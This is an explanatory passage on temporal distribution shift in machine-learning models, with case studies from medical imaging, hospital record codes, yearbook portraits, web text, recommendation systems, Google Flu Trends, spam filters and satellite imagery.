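Replacing a machine can have the same effect as maintaining one. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system that reads mammograms for the British screening program. The system scores each case and recommends recalling the woman for further examination if the score exceeds a threshold. In the older images, mostly from 2015 and 2016, it recommended recalling 6.3% of women imaged on one model of X-ray machine and 10.9% of those imaged on the same manufacturer's newer model.

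Kelly and colleagues had set the thresholds on data from around 2016. When they ran the system at two screening services in late 2023, without letting it influence care, it recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women. The first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Yet the system still ranked cases as well as before. Its AUC was 0.98 in both periods. (The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

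An offset would produce this combination, because if every score rises by the same amount, their order stays the same but more of them exceed the threshold. Kelly and colleagues also used the remedy for an offset. They raised the thresholds after about two weeks, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The new machines were probably not the only cause, since the patients and the habits of the human readers had also changed. Kelly and colleagues expect that larger changes in how the machines take images may require retraining.

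### A hospital's new record system

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record-keeping software in its intensive care units. Every clinical measurement got a new code, with heart rate changing from 211 to 220045. If a model trained on the old records takes each code as a separate input, its heart-rate input is empty for data from the new system, and the new heart-rate values are stored under a code that was absent from its training data.

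Researchers had used this hospital's data for years without noticing the consequences, because the public version of the database, MIMIC-III, disguises the dates to protect patients. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) got permission to use the true years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*. They studied 21,877 first stays in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. Their models used 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in the unit, as 7.4% did, and whether the stay would exceed three days. In the main comparison, they retrained the models for each test year from 2003 onward, using data from all earlier years.

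With the raw codes as inputs, every type of model became much worse at predicting deaths after the switch. The AUC of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from its level in the first test year by up to 0.29 for deaths and up to 0.10 for long stays. Yearly retraining did not help much at first. Most models were slow to recover even when records from the new system were in the training data, and only a neural network designed for data with many missing values began to recover after about two years. A plausible reason is that the old records still far outnumbered the new ones.

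Nestor and colleagues then had experts sort the 181 codes into 68 clinical categories, so that codes 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate". The largest falls in performance shrank to 0.06 for predicting deaths and 0.03 for predicting long stays. An automatic grouping based on the codes' written descriptions helped some types of model but not the random forest.

The repair required no outcomes from the new system, so someone who knows what the codes mean can build the categories on the day of the switch. A fall of 0.06 remained, but it includes the effects of all the changes over a decade, so one cannot attribute it to the software alone.

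Putting a model into use can also change the kind of records it receives. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, studied a model that predicts *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. They developed it on data from a research warehouse, which receives records a day to a week late, in a more complete and processed form. In daily use, the model needed a separate feed of data less than eight hours old. Staff sometimes enter a patient's vital signs later and backdate them, so the warehouse may contain values that the live feed lacked at the time.

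The AUC was 0.778 on warehouse data from 2019–2020 and 0.767 in live use in 2020–2021, a difference well within the margin of error. But the predicted probabilities clearly became less accurate, as the Brier score (their mean squared error) rose from 0.163 to 0.189. To find the cause, Ötles and colleagues later extracted the live year's data again from the warehouse. The two versions covered the same period at the same hospital, so differences between them came from the data pipeline. These differences explained most of the decline, even though the live year fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the researchers had compared only past and live performance, they would have attributed the decline to the passage of time.

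### Revised diagnosis codes

In October 2015 the United States switched from recording diagnoses with the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), which had about 14,600 codes, to the tenth (ICD-10), which had about 71,500. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined insurance claims from more than 18 million people a month and found that 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes in the first month.

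Old codes cannot always be matched one-to-one with new ones. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* reports a study of Medicaid records in which 36% of the mappings from old codes to new ones were ambiguous or complex. Insurers and researchers therefore usually group the codes into broader categories, much as Nestor and colleagues did with measurements. But grouping can introduce its own shift. In one widely used system, the recorded rate of heart attacks jumped by 131.5% at the transition, while in another it showed no meaningful change. The first system had just begun to count a common type of heart attack in that category, and the second had always counted it. The rates for about 16% of the categories in the two systems immediately rose or fell by at least 20%, but the rates for the World Health Organization's 19 very broad chapters all changed by less than that.

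Such jumps can worsen the predictions of a model that uses diagnoses as inputs. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) used later data from the same Boston hospital to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They imitated a commercial product by the hospital software company Epic, using the kinds of inputs that product is known to use. They trained a recurrent neural network and a simpler logistic regression on patients from 2008–2010, once with diagnosis codes and once without. The table shows the AUC on test patients from each period.

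| Model | Diagnosis codes | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | included | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network | left out | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | included | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression | left out | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

With the codes, the neural network ended up barely better than guessing. Without them, its score fell by only 0.045. The codes had contributed almost nothing, since a network trained and tested on a random mixture of all years scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without. Yang and colleagues conclude that the new codes were a major cause of the decline. That holds for the neural network, but the logistic regression's score fell by about 0.08 with or without the codes, so something else must have caused its decline.

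### When the labels change

Hospitals also use models to assign diagnosis codes to written records. After a revision, the old training examples carry labels that no longer exist, but they can still be useful. *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) trained models on records with ICD-9 labels together with records with ICD-10 labels. This improved the prediction of ICD-10 codes by about two points on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives rare codes the same weight as common ones.

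A change in a label's definition is harder to notice when the label keeps its name. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient belongs in the heart-attack category that jumped by 131.5%. Even if it had been perfect under the old rule, it would miss about 57% of the cases under the new one, with no change in the patients or in the model's inputs. Correcting the inputs cannot help, because the change is in $Y$. The measured error rises, though the model may be as good as before at finding the patients it was built to find.

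The sepsis labels of Yang and colleagues changed even though the written rule stayed the same. The rule dates the onset of sepsis by a worsening of the patient's organ function around the time doctors suspect an infection. The records show this suspicion only indirectly, through orders for both antibiotics and a microbiology sample. Over the decade, doctors took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset rose from 9 hours to 12. A patient with the same illness at the same hour could therefore get a later recorded onset. The inputs changed too, because the model received data up to six hours before the recorded onset, and the study excluded patients with an onset in the first six hours.

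Clinicians whom Yang and colleagues interviewed suggested that the sampling changed because the hospital had acquired or partnered with several others. This brought in different patients and may have altered its staff's routines.

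## Changes in people: behavior, language and style

When doctors order fewer samples, a hospital's records change even if its equipment and software stay the same. People's habits also shape most other data that models learn from, including photographs, headlines, product reviews and web searches. Some habits change independently of any model, while others change in response to one, as when spammers learn what a filter looks for.

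### Portraits and fashion

The Yearbook dataset is a popular test case because changing fashions visibly alter how the students look. In *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 949 scanned yearbooks from American high schools, dating from 1905 to 2013, with 154,976 portraits of graduating students. They kept the 37,921 front-facing portraits, converted them to grayscale, and cropped and aligned the faces, so pose and color vary far less than in an unfiltered collection. Researchers who study temporal shift usually shrink the photos to 32 by 32 pixels and train a model to tell male students from female ones.

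Women's hair went from finger waves in the 1930s to pin curls in the 1940s, bobs and "winged" flips in the 1960s, long hair and Afros in the 1970s and perms in the 1980s. Men wore suits throughout. Ginosar and her coauthors also measured smiles by the curve of the lips and found that they grew quickly until the 1950s, shrank somewhat in the 1960s and then grew again. Women consistently smiled more than men. The older scans are also less sharp. The population changed too, since fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds finished high school in the early 1900s and almost 50% did by the end of the 1960s.

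One can test whether $P(X)$ changes over time by training a model to predict when a portrait was taken. Ginosar and colleagues did this with women's portraits from 1928 to 2010. Their network predicted the exact year 11.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% by chance, and half of its predictions were within four years of the correct year. Any training and test portraits from the same school were taken at least ten years apart, so the network could gain little from recognizing a school's photographer or scanner.

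In a made-up example of how a cue can fail, a model uses only hair length to predict whether a student is a woman. Half of the students are women. In 1950, 70% of the women and 2% of the men have long hair, so a long-haired student is a woman 97% of the time, and the model is wrong about 16% of students. By 1980, 85% of the women and 40% of the men have long hair, so a long-haired student is a woman only 68% of the time, and the model's error rises to 27.5%. Retraining the model would not help, because the old rule is still the best one available from hair length alone. Half of the students are still women, so $P(Y)$ is the same, but $P(X\mid Y)$ has changed and $P(Y\mid X)$ with it.

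When the input is the whole original photograph, the same change is mostly covariate shift. Ginosar and her coauthors had no record of each student's sex, so they sorted the portraits with a classifier and paid crowd workers to settle the difficult cases. Because the labels come from the pictures, a given picture would get much the same label whatever its date, and $P(Y\mid X)$ should be nearly fixed. The shift harms a model that has learned to rely on hair instead of faces. Holzinger and Colletti consider their results on these portraits consistent with both covariate shift and concept shift. Both could be present, because a 32-by-32 image loses much of the detail that would identify an unusual portrait.

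Fashion does not move steadily away from where it started. Of the 21 models that Holzinger and Colletti trained on portraits up to 1978, 18 did better on later years than on 1978, possibly because men's and women's hair was unusually similar in the late 1970s.

### Words and what they indicate

Yao and colleagues took another of their datasets from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers. The dataset contains about two million titles from 2007 to 2022, and the task is to predict which of 172 subject categories a paper belongs to. Their example is the phrase "neural network attack", which was at first used mostly in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. According to *Temporal Generalization* (2025), the language of these titles changes gradually, with occasional abrupt shifts when a new field or term appears.

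Label shift could explain this result, even though the phrase looks like a clear case of concept shift. Suppose the phrase occurs in 2% of security titles and 0.2% of machine-learning titles. If the two fields publish equally many papers, 91% of the papers with the phrase are about security. If machine learning then grows to ten times the size of security, that share falls to 50%, although neither field uses the phrase differently. To tell label shift from concept shift, one would have to count how often the phrase occurs in each field each year. The growth of some fields probably explains at least part of the change, because Yao and his coauthors found that the mix of labels changed over time in all their classification datasets.

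Their news dataset consists of about 64,000 headlines from HuffPost, an American news site, from 2012 to 2018. The model has to predict each headline's section, such as Tech, Sports or Crime. One Tech headline from the training years is about the failure of an app in Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and one from the test years is about a Tesla that may have crashed on autopilot. Both stories belong in Tech by the same standards, so this is covariate shift, but a model trained on the early years may have seen few headlines about self-driving cars. Yao and his coauthors kept only the 11 sections, out of 41, that appear in every year, so the dataset leaves out changes caused by opening and closing sections.

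In reviews, a word can shift from negative to positive over time. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) mentions "sick" and "fire" as words that may change this way. This is concept shift, at least when the model's input has too little context to show which sense the writer meant.

The largest review dataset in this research is Amazon Reviews 2023, with 571.54 million reviews in 33 product categories, written between May 1996 and September 2023. Each review has a date, text and a rating from one to five stars. Holzinger and Colletti used 300,000 of these reviews, from 2014 onward, to train models that predict the rating from the text. They attribute the shift to changes in language, in consumer behavior and in how people use the site.

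Changes in ratings are harder to interpret because reviewers supply the labels as well as the texts. If "works fine" used to come with five stars and now comes with four, the phrase may have come to express weaker praise, or reviewers may have become stricter. Both changes are concept shifts. Stricter reviewers would lower the average rating for most phrases at once, while a change of meaning would affect only some.

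In *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts*, Liu, Han and Huang (2025) measured how much such changes matter in four languages. They trained classifiers to predict the star ratings of reviews from the website Trustpilot. They divided the English, French and German reviews into single years from 2011 to 2014, and the Danish reviews into two-year periods from 2007 to 2014. For every pair of periods within a language, they trained a classifier on one and tested it on the other. Because reviews from some periods may be harder to classify, they then subtracted the score of a classifier trained on the test period itself. They also used the same amount of data for every period within a language.

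English, French and Danish classifiers trained on the first period did more than 3% worse on the last period than classifiers trained on that period, a modest loss within three years. The losses were usually smaller between neighboring periods. Liu and colleagues do not separate changes in wording from changes in how often people give each rating, so either could explain the result.

General web text changes too. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three large collections of web pages from 2013 onward that developers use to train language models. The mix of topics and the mix of parts of speech moved further from their 2013 values almost every year. To test whether this affects models, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter language model on each year's text. Relative to a model trained on the test year, each model did best on text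 from years close to its own training year.

Some of this shift comes from how the text was gathered. All three collections draw on Common Crawl, an organization that copies web pages. In 2017 it widened its coverage, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. The mix of topics changed more sharply that year than in any other. The wider coverage is a change in measurement, much like a new sensor, and following the same websites over time could separate its effect from changes in language.

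### Changing tastes

Recommendation systems have to predict what people will like, and people's tastes change. Yehuda Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009) is the classic study. Koren used film ratings from Netflix and predicted the rating that user $u$ would give film $i$ at time $t$. In simplified form, the model is

$$\hat r_{ui}(t)=\mu+b_i(t)+b_u(t)+q_i^{\top}p_u(t)$$

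where $\mu$ is the average rating, $b_i(t)$ is how far the film is above or below average, and $b_u(t)$ is how generous the user is. The vector $q_i$ describes the film's characteristics, such as how much action it has, and $p_u(t)$ describes how much the user likes each of them. If the input is the pair of user and film, a change in any of the three time-dependent terms is a concept shift, but only the last is a change of taste. A user who starts giving three stars to films that would once have earned four may like the same films as ever.

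The average rating on Netflix jumped from about 3.4 to more than 3.6 stars in early 2004. Koren considered several explanations. Netflix may have become better at recommending films, so that people watched more of what they liked. This would have changed the pairs of users and films, which is covariate shift. Or a redesign of the site may have changed how people used the stars, so that the same person would have rated the same film higher, which is concept shift. The overall average cannot distinguish these explanations, but the separate terms of Koren's model help to, because a change in how people use the stars should raise ratings for all kinds of films.

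People's interests on discussion forums can change faster than that. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Without retraining, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks. With retraining at weeks 13, 26 and 39, it mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70. An AUC below 0.5 means that the questions the classifier ranked higher tended to get less engagement than those it ranked lower. This points to concept shift, since a change in the mix of questions alone would be more likely to weaken the ranking than to reverse it.

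### Google Flu Trends

The most famous failure of a model of human behavior began in 2008, when Google started estimating flu levels in the United States from web searches. Its engineers compared the 50 million most common searches with data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which reports the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. They selected the 45 searches that best matched the data and fitted a linear model. The CDC's figures took one to two weeks to come out, while Google's took about a day.

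*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the two over ten seasons. The table shows the national results for the three most important epidemics. The last column compares total excess illness, meaning visits above the level expected without an epidemic.

| Epidemic | Peak, CDC | Peak, Google | Google's excess relative to the CDC's |
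|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (swine flu, original model) | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 (swine flu, revised model) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 (revised model) | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 |

The original model missed the first wave of swine flu almost completely. Google then revised it with data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic, and the revised model later overestimated flu.

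Reports differ on the size of Google Flu Trends' 2013 error because they compare different figures. *When Google got flu wrong*, a news report in *Nature*, called Google's peak "almost double" the CDC's. InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* compared figures for the week of January 13, when Google's was 10.56% and the CDC's was 4.52%, a ratio of 2.3. This ratio is larger because Google's estimates peaked three weeks after the CDC's, when the actual level had already fallen.

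Flu Trends' estimates still rose and fell with the real epidemic. In the 2012–13 season they accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's figures, but they rose about 1.9 points for every one-point rise in those figures. Olson and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations had relied on correlation, which does not reveal errors of scale.

Experts proposed three main explanations. Google said news coverage had led worried people to search for flu when they were not ill. There was plenty of such coverage, and New York State declared a public-health emergency in January 2013. News had distorted the data before. According to InformationWeek, a *New York Times* article in 2008 printed one of the searches that Flu Trends monitored, and many readers tried it. But a scare in one winter cannot explain why Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August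 2011.

The second explanation is that Google had changed its search engine. In June 2011 it announced that it had begun to suggest additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it would show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could lead someone with a cold to search for flu. Their timing fits the long run of overestimates, and searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold correlated closely with the errors. This seems the best of the three explanations for those overestimates. But Google never published the list of 45 searches, so outsiders could not check whether it included the affected ones.

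The third is overfitting. With 50 million candidate searches and only 1,152 data points, some searches were bound to match the flu by chance or because they are also seasonal. The engineers had removed searches about high-school basketball for this reason. If other seasonal searches remained, the model was partly detecting winter, which would help explain why it missed an epidemic in spring. Overfitting is a weaker explanation for why the revised model overestimated flu for two years. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, adds that the system could not distinguish flu from illnesses with similar symptoms.

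In the first two explanations, people search more at a given level of flu. This changes $P(X\mid Y)$, so the same search volume now indicates less flu, which is a concept shift. In the third, the model had learned a coincidental correlation that held in ordinary winters but did not hold in a new kind of epidemic.

The drift was easy to detect because the CDC published the correct figures within two weeks. A simple forecast from these delayed figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. A model that used both, along with Flu Trends' recent errors, had an average error of 0.23, so the searches still contained useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

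### Predictions that change what they predict

If the second explanation is right, Google's own suggestions changed the searches that Flu Trends was counting. A model's predictions can have the same effect on the outcomes it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of examples that results when someone deploys the model with parameters $\theta$. The risk of a model then depends on $\theta$ twice:

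$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $z$ is a labeled example. Changing the parameters changes the model's predictions, as in ordinary learning, but also the data on which the model will be evaluated.

Suppose a navigation app shows drivers the expected travel time on a road. When it shows $\theta$ minutes, some drivers choose another route, and the average trip takes $50-0.5\,\theta$ minutes. The app starts by showing 40 minutes, which was accurate before launch. Some drivers avoid the road, and the trip takes 30 minutes. The engineers retrain the model, the app shows 30, some drivers return, and the trip takes 35. The next forecasts are 35, 32.5 and 33.75, and they settle at 33.3, where the forecast is correct once people have reacted to it. Perdomo et al. call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces would give the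 same model.

Retraining does not always converge. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that the trip takes $70-1.5\,\theta$ minutes, an initial forecast of 40 produces trips of 10 minutes, and a forecast of 10 then produces trips of 55. Each correction overshoots by more than the last. Perdomo and his coauthors prove that repeated retraining converges if the distribution reacts weakly enough to changes in $\theta$, given a loss that is smooth and has a single, well-defined minimum. With squared error, as here, the trip time must change by less than one minute per minute of forecast.

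A stable model is not necessarily the best one. It is the best in the navigation example, but in other cases a different model might produce data that are easier to predict, and so have a lower $PR(\theta)$. Ordinary retraining would not find that model, because it fits each new batch of data without accounting for how the model affects the data.

### Adversaries

Unlike drivers who avoid a slow road, spammers want the model to fail. In the original mail stream, 31% of all mail was spam and 6% was legitimate mail with the telltale word. If the spammers remove the word from all their messages, the filter misses all the spam and flags only legitimate mail, and its error rate rises from 13% to 37%. The share of spam is still 31% and legitimate senders write as before, so only $P(X\mid Y)$ for spam has changed. As a result, the chance that an email with the word is spam falls from 80% to zero.

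Retraining on the new mail gives a filter that flags nothing and is wrong 31% of the time. A better filter must use another cue, which spammers then have a reason to remove. $D(\theta)$ can describe this too, but there may be no stable model for retraining to reach. The defender's best hope is a cue that is hard to remove, such as the link that a spammer needs the reader to click.

Malware detectors also do worse on newer data. *TESSERACT* (2019), by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, tested detectors on about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Earlier publications had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score is high only if a detector finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms. When Pendlebury and his coauthors trained one well-known detector on the first year of apps and tested it on the next two, its F1 score averaged about 0.58. Part of the difference is because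 their tests contained a smaller, more realistic share of malware, and the rest is due to the passage of time.

These results do not show that malware authors were responding to that particular detector, which came from academic research. They had more reason to evade commercial antivirus products. Android and legitimate apps also changed.

### Time or deployment

In Perdomo's definition, $D(\theta)$ depends only on which model is in use, not on time, so if the app kept showing 33.3 minutes, travel times would never drift. But the data differ before and after launch, so this is still a temporal distribution shift, though the deployment causes it.

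In practice, changes that people make in response to a model are hard to separate from changes that would have happened anyway, because people take time to react. A spam filter can stay the same for months while one spammer after another discovers how to avoid it. $P_t$ then changes every week while $\theta$ stays fixed, and someone who sees only the filter's error rate could not tell this from an ordinary change in language.

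An experiment can sometimes show whether a model's predictions caused a change in the data. If a navigation app shows its forecast in only one of two similar cities, a change in travel times that occurs in both is due to something else, and a change that occurs only in the city with the forecast is probably due to the forecast. This works less well for spam. A spammer who rewrites a message to get past one service's filter will probably send the new version to everyone, including users of a service without the filter, so the comparison group changes too.

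The same difficulty arises with AI-written web text. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of such text on two of their three collections. The estimated share was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and rose sharply afterwards, as did the frequency of four expressions associated with language models, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". Detectors make mistakes, but both measures show the same rise. There is no comparable web without ChatGPT, so the evidence for its influence is mostly the timing. The other trends in web text began years before 2022, so AI writing cannot be their only cause, though it may have accelerated them.

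## How temporal shift differs from domain shift

Sensor offsets, the tests doctors order, and patients' habits can differ between two hospitals, but they can also change over time at one hospital. It is therefore not obvious that temporal shift is a separate problem, since one could treat each year as another domain.

Researchers describe the relationship between temporal shift and domain shift differently. Iovine and colleagues contrast temporal shift, which emerges as the world changes, with domain shift, where the datasets come from distinct environments or sources. Yao and colleagues also distinguish timestamps from domains. *Temporal Generalization*, however, presents generalizing to the future as a special case of domain generalization in which the domains have an order.

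The two views are compatible, because a special case can have useful properties that the general case lacks. In practice, the distinction matters only if knowing the time order helps a learner.

### What dates add

The case for distinguishing temporal shift from domain shift is that dates carry information that an unordered set of domains lacks. Suppose that 80% of the emails containing a certain word were spam in 2021, 70% in 2022, 60% in 2023 and 50% in 2024. Someone who knows the years might reasonably predict 40% for 2025. If the same four figures came from four countries in a single year, there would be no trend to extend to a fifth country, and the average, 65%, would be a sensible guess. The learner has a sequence of distributions $(P_1,P_2,P_3,P_4)$ in the first case but only a set $\{P_1,P_2,P_3,P_4\}$ in the second.

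Order alone does not distinguish time from other domains, because some of those can be ordered too. Clinics can be ordered by latitude, and the groups in a drug trial by dose. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, includes satellite images and mentions that they may change smoothly from one location to the next.

Time is unusual in that a model in everyday use nearly always has to extrapolate beyond the last observation. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of a 50 mg dose can run trials at 40 mg and 60 mg, but nobody can collect data from 2031 to help a model work in 2030. But researchers sometimes have to predict the effect of a dose higher than any yet tested, and a historian may train a model on portraits from 1950 and 1970 to classify portraits from 1960.

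This also affects testing. The task in the PovertyMap dataset is to predict wealth in 23 African countries from satellite images. WILDS, the benchmark that includes it, divides the countries between training and test sets at random, in five ways. That is sensible if a new country is likely to resemble the others about as much as they resemble one another. A random split of years, however, could put 2011 and 2013 in the training set and 2012 in the test set, which involves no extrapolation.

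Neighboring periods also tend to be alike, which helps with extrapolation, and mathematical guarantees for learning under gradual change rely on a limit to how far $P_t$ moves at each step. Results on the satellite images in WILDS are consistent with this pattern. A model trained on images from before 2013 correctly classified 59.7% of other images from those years, 53.0% of images from 2016 onward, and 48.1% of those from 2017, the last year.

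In other data, examples closer in time are not always more similar. When the Boston hospital changed its software in 2008, records from just before and just after the switch had different codes for heart rate, while records from 2003 and 2007 used the same code. With seasonal data, last January can be a better guide to this January than October is. Fashion can also disrupt the pattern, as when models did better on yearbook portraits from later years than on those from 1978.

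The date can still be informative. When data are seasonal, it identifies the past months most worth learning from, and in Boston, it identifies the records that use the old codes. But using it this way requires knowing about the season or the software. No trend in the records before 2008 would have predicted the switch.

Yao and colleagues add that a stream of dated examples has no domain boundaries. Medical data already come divided by hospital, but someone has to decide whether to divide a stream of emails into weeks, months or years. Geographic boundaries are partly a matter of choice too. WILDS groups its satellite images into five large regions, while *OT on the Map* (2026), a study of geographic shift, uses countries because the regions vary so much internally. Some domains are effectively periods of time. In the RxRx1 dataset, also part of WILDS, the task is to recognize which genetic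 treatment a group of cells has received, and each domain is a batch of experiments that a laboratory ran at about the same time.

Data from a stream also keep arriving, so a learner can check its earlier predictions and update the model. Domain generalization, by definition, allows no data from the target domain. This difference depends more on the rules of the task than on the type of shift. A model inside a medical device may never be updated, even though its data change over time, and in the main test of Wild-Time, a model receives no new data after the split date. A model for a new hospital, however, can often learn from that hospital's first patients.

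None of these properties belongs to time alone, and a temporal shift can lack most of them. Still, all of them often occur together when a model is in everyday use, which is rare across a set of places. Even then, the order in time helps only if we assume something that connects the past to the future. For example, if the share of spam returns to 80% in 2025, the trend's forecast of 40% is off by 40 points, while the average is off by only 15. Without strong assumptions or access to future data, the future can be arbitrarily different, as *Temporal Generalization* points out, and the same is true of an unseen hospital.

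### A shuffling test

One can test whether a method uses the order of its training periods by relabeling the periods at random, so that, for example, all the data from 2021 carry the label 2023, and training the model again. The examples from each period must stay together, and the test period must stay the same. If the result changes no more than it usually does between training runs, the method treats the periods as unordered domains.

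CORAL is a popular method for making a neural network's features, the numbers it computes from an input before making a prediction, look alike in every domain. In simplified form, it minimizes

$$\text{average loss}+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert^2$$

where $C_i$ is the covariance matrix of the features in domain $i$, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. WILDS applied CORAL to the satellite images with years as domains. The sum covers every pair of years, so exchanging their labels leaves it the same. The penalty pulls the features for 2003 toward those for 2012 as strongly as toward those for 2004. CORAL therefore treats years as mere domains.

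Yao and colleagues use CORAL-T, a modified version of CORAL whose domains are overlapping windows of time. With four years and windows of two, the domains are years 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Swapping the year labels of years 2 and 4 puts the data from years 1 and 4 in the first window, so the result can change. CORAL-T uses the order of the years to decide which ones to pool, but its penalty ignores the order of the windows.

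A method that fits a trend gives a different result after shuffling. *Temporal Generalization* examines a simple one that extrapolates a model's parameters $\theta$. For periods of equal length, the forecast is

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far to continue the latest change. Suppose the only parameter is the share of spam among emails with the word, and $\alpha=1$. In the correct order, 80, 70, 60 and 50%, the forecast is 50 − 10, or 40%. If shuffling gives the order 70, 50, 60 and 80%, the forecast is 80 + 20, or 100%. The average of the four years is 65% either way.

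Simply using the latest year's figure also depends on the order, since it gives 50% before shuffling and 80% afterwards. A method can therefore use dates without forecasting. A method can also depend on the order through its training procedure. *Temporal Generalization* also tests averages of models from different periods. Shuffling the data beforehand could change even an equal average, because each model starts its training from the parameters of the previous one.

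This test does not show whether a method is good. Finding out whether the order helps requires comparing accuracy on later data with and without shuffling. If the trend method is just as accurate after shuffling, the order did not help on that dataset.

### Satellite images by year and region

The satellite images in WILDS, from a collection called Functional Map of the World (FMoW), vary in both time and place. The task is to classify the building or land in each image into one of 62 categories, such as shopping mall or road bridge. WILDS defines a domain here as a combination of a year and one of five regions. The training set contains 76,863 images from before 2013, and every region appears in both the training and the test data. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) on test images from each region, averaged over three training runs.

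| Region | Before 2013 | 2016 and later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |

WILDS evaluates models mainly by accuracy in their worst region, which fell from 58.3% to 32.3%. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which uses the same images, describes the later figure as reflecting a shift across both time and regions. The 26-point fall compares different regions, because the later figure is for Africa, while the lowest scores before 2013 were in Europe and Asia. Africa was then one of the two best regions. Its own accuracy fell by almost 37 points, although its earlier score is less certain than the others because it comes from relatively few images.

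When the test images came from the training years, the model did well in Africa, so the difference between regions did no harm by itself. On later images, the model lost between 3 and 11 points in the other four regions and much more in Africa. Because the effect of time depends on the place, it would be a mistake to divide the loss in Africa into a part due to time and a part due to place.

WILDS also reports a model trained on the same number of images, half of them from 2013–2018. Its accuracy on the later test images was 57.4% overall and 48.6% in the worst region. Including recent images in training raised worst-region accuracy by 16 points, so much of the loss came from training without them rather than from the later images being harder to classify.

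A shortage of African training images does not explain the drop in accuracy well, since Oceania had even fewer images and its accuracy fell much less. WILDS suggests that Africa may have changed more than other regions. It also mentions label shift, because African images include far fewer recreational facilities and far more single residential units than images from elsewhere. But the model did well in Africa before 2013, so this difference can explain the drop only if it grew after that. WILDS found no similarly large label shift between the earlier and later images overall, though Africa supplies few of the images, so a change there could have gone unnoticed.

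If the later African images come from different countries than the earlier ones, a difference between countries will look like a change over time. *OT on the Map* uses images from only 2016 and 2017 to reduce the effect of time when it compares countries. Comparing the same countries in different years would instead isolate the effect of time.

Iovine and colleagues use the FMoW images to study temporal shift, though they acknowledge that the images combine temporal and spatial factors. Yao and colleagues also use the images to study temporal shift, and they pool the regions. With training data up to 2015, their average accuracy falls from 58.1% to 54.1%, but this average doesn't show whether one region accounts for most of the loss.

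### A hospital replaces its scanner

A new scanner is a simpler mixed case. It is a new domain because it is a new source of images, and it also changes the hospital's data over time. If the hospital moves its patients to the new scanner in stages, the change is gradual in the sense defined earlier, because the data are a mixture in which the new distribution's share grows.

Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of images from the old scanner and 15% of images from the new one. The hospital uses only the old scanner in the first month, then moves another quarter of its patients to the new one each month. The model's error rate rises from 5% in the first month to 7.5%, 10%, 12.5% and finally 15% in the fifth. It will stay at 15% in the sixth month because the hospital has finished replacing the scanner, although a trend line fitted to the first five months would predict 17.5%.

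In this example, the date adds no information once we know which scanner produced an image. The most useful training data may be old images from another hospital that bought the new scanner years ago. If the scanners also age, each scanner's images change over time and the date becomes informative again. To check for this, the hospital could compare early and late images from the same scanner.

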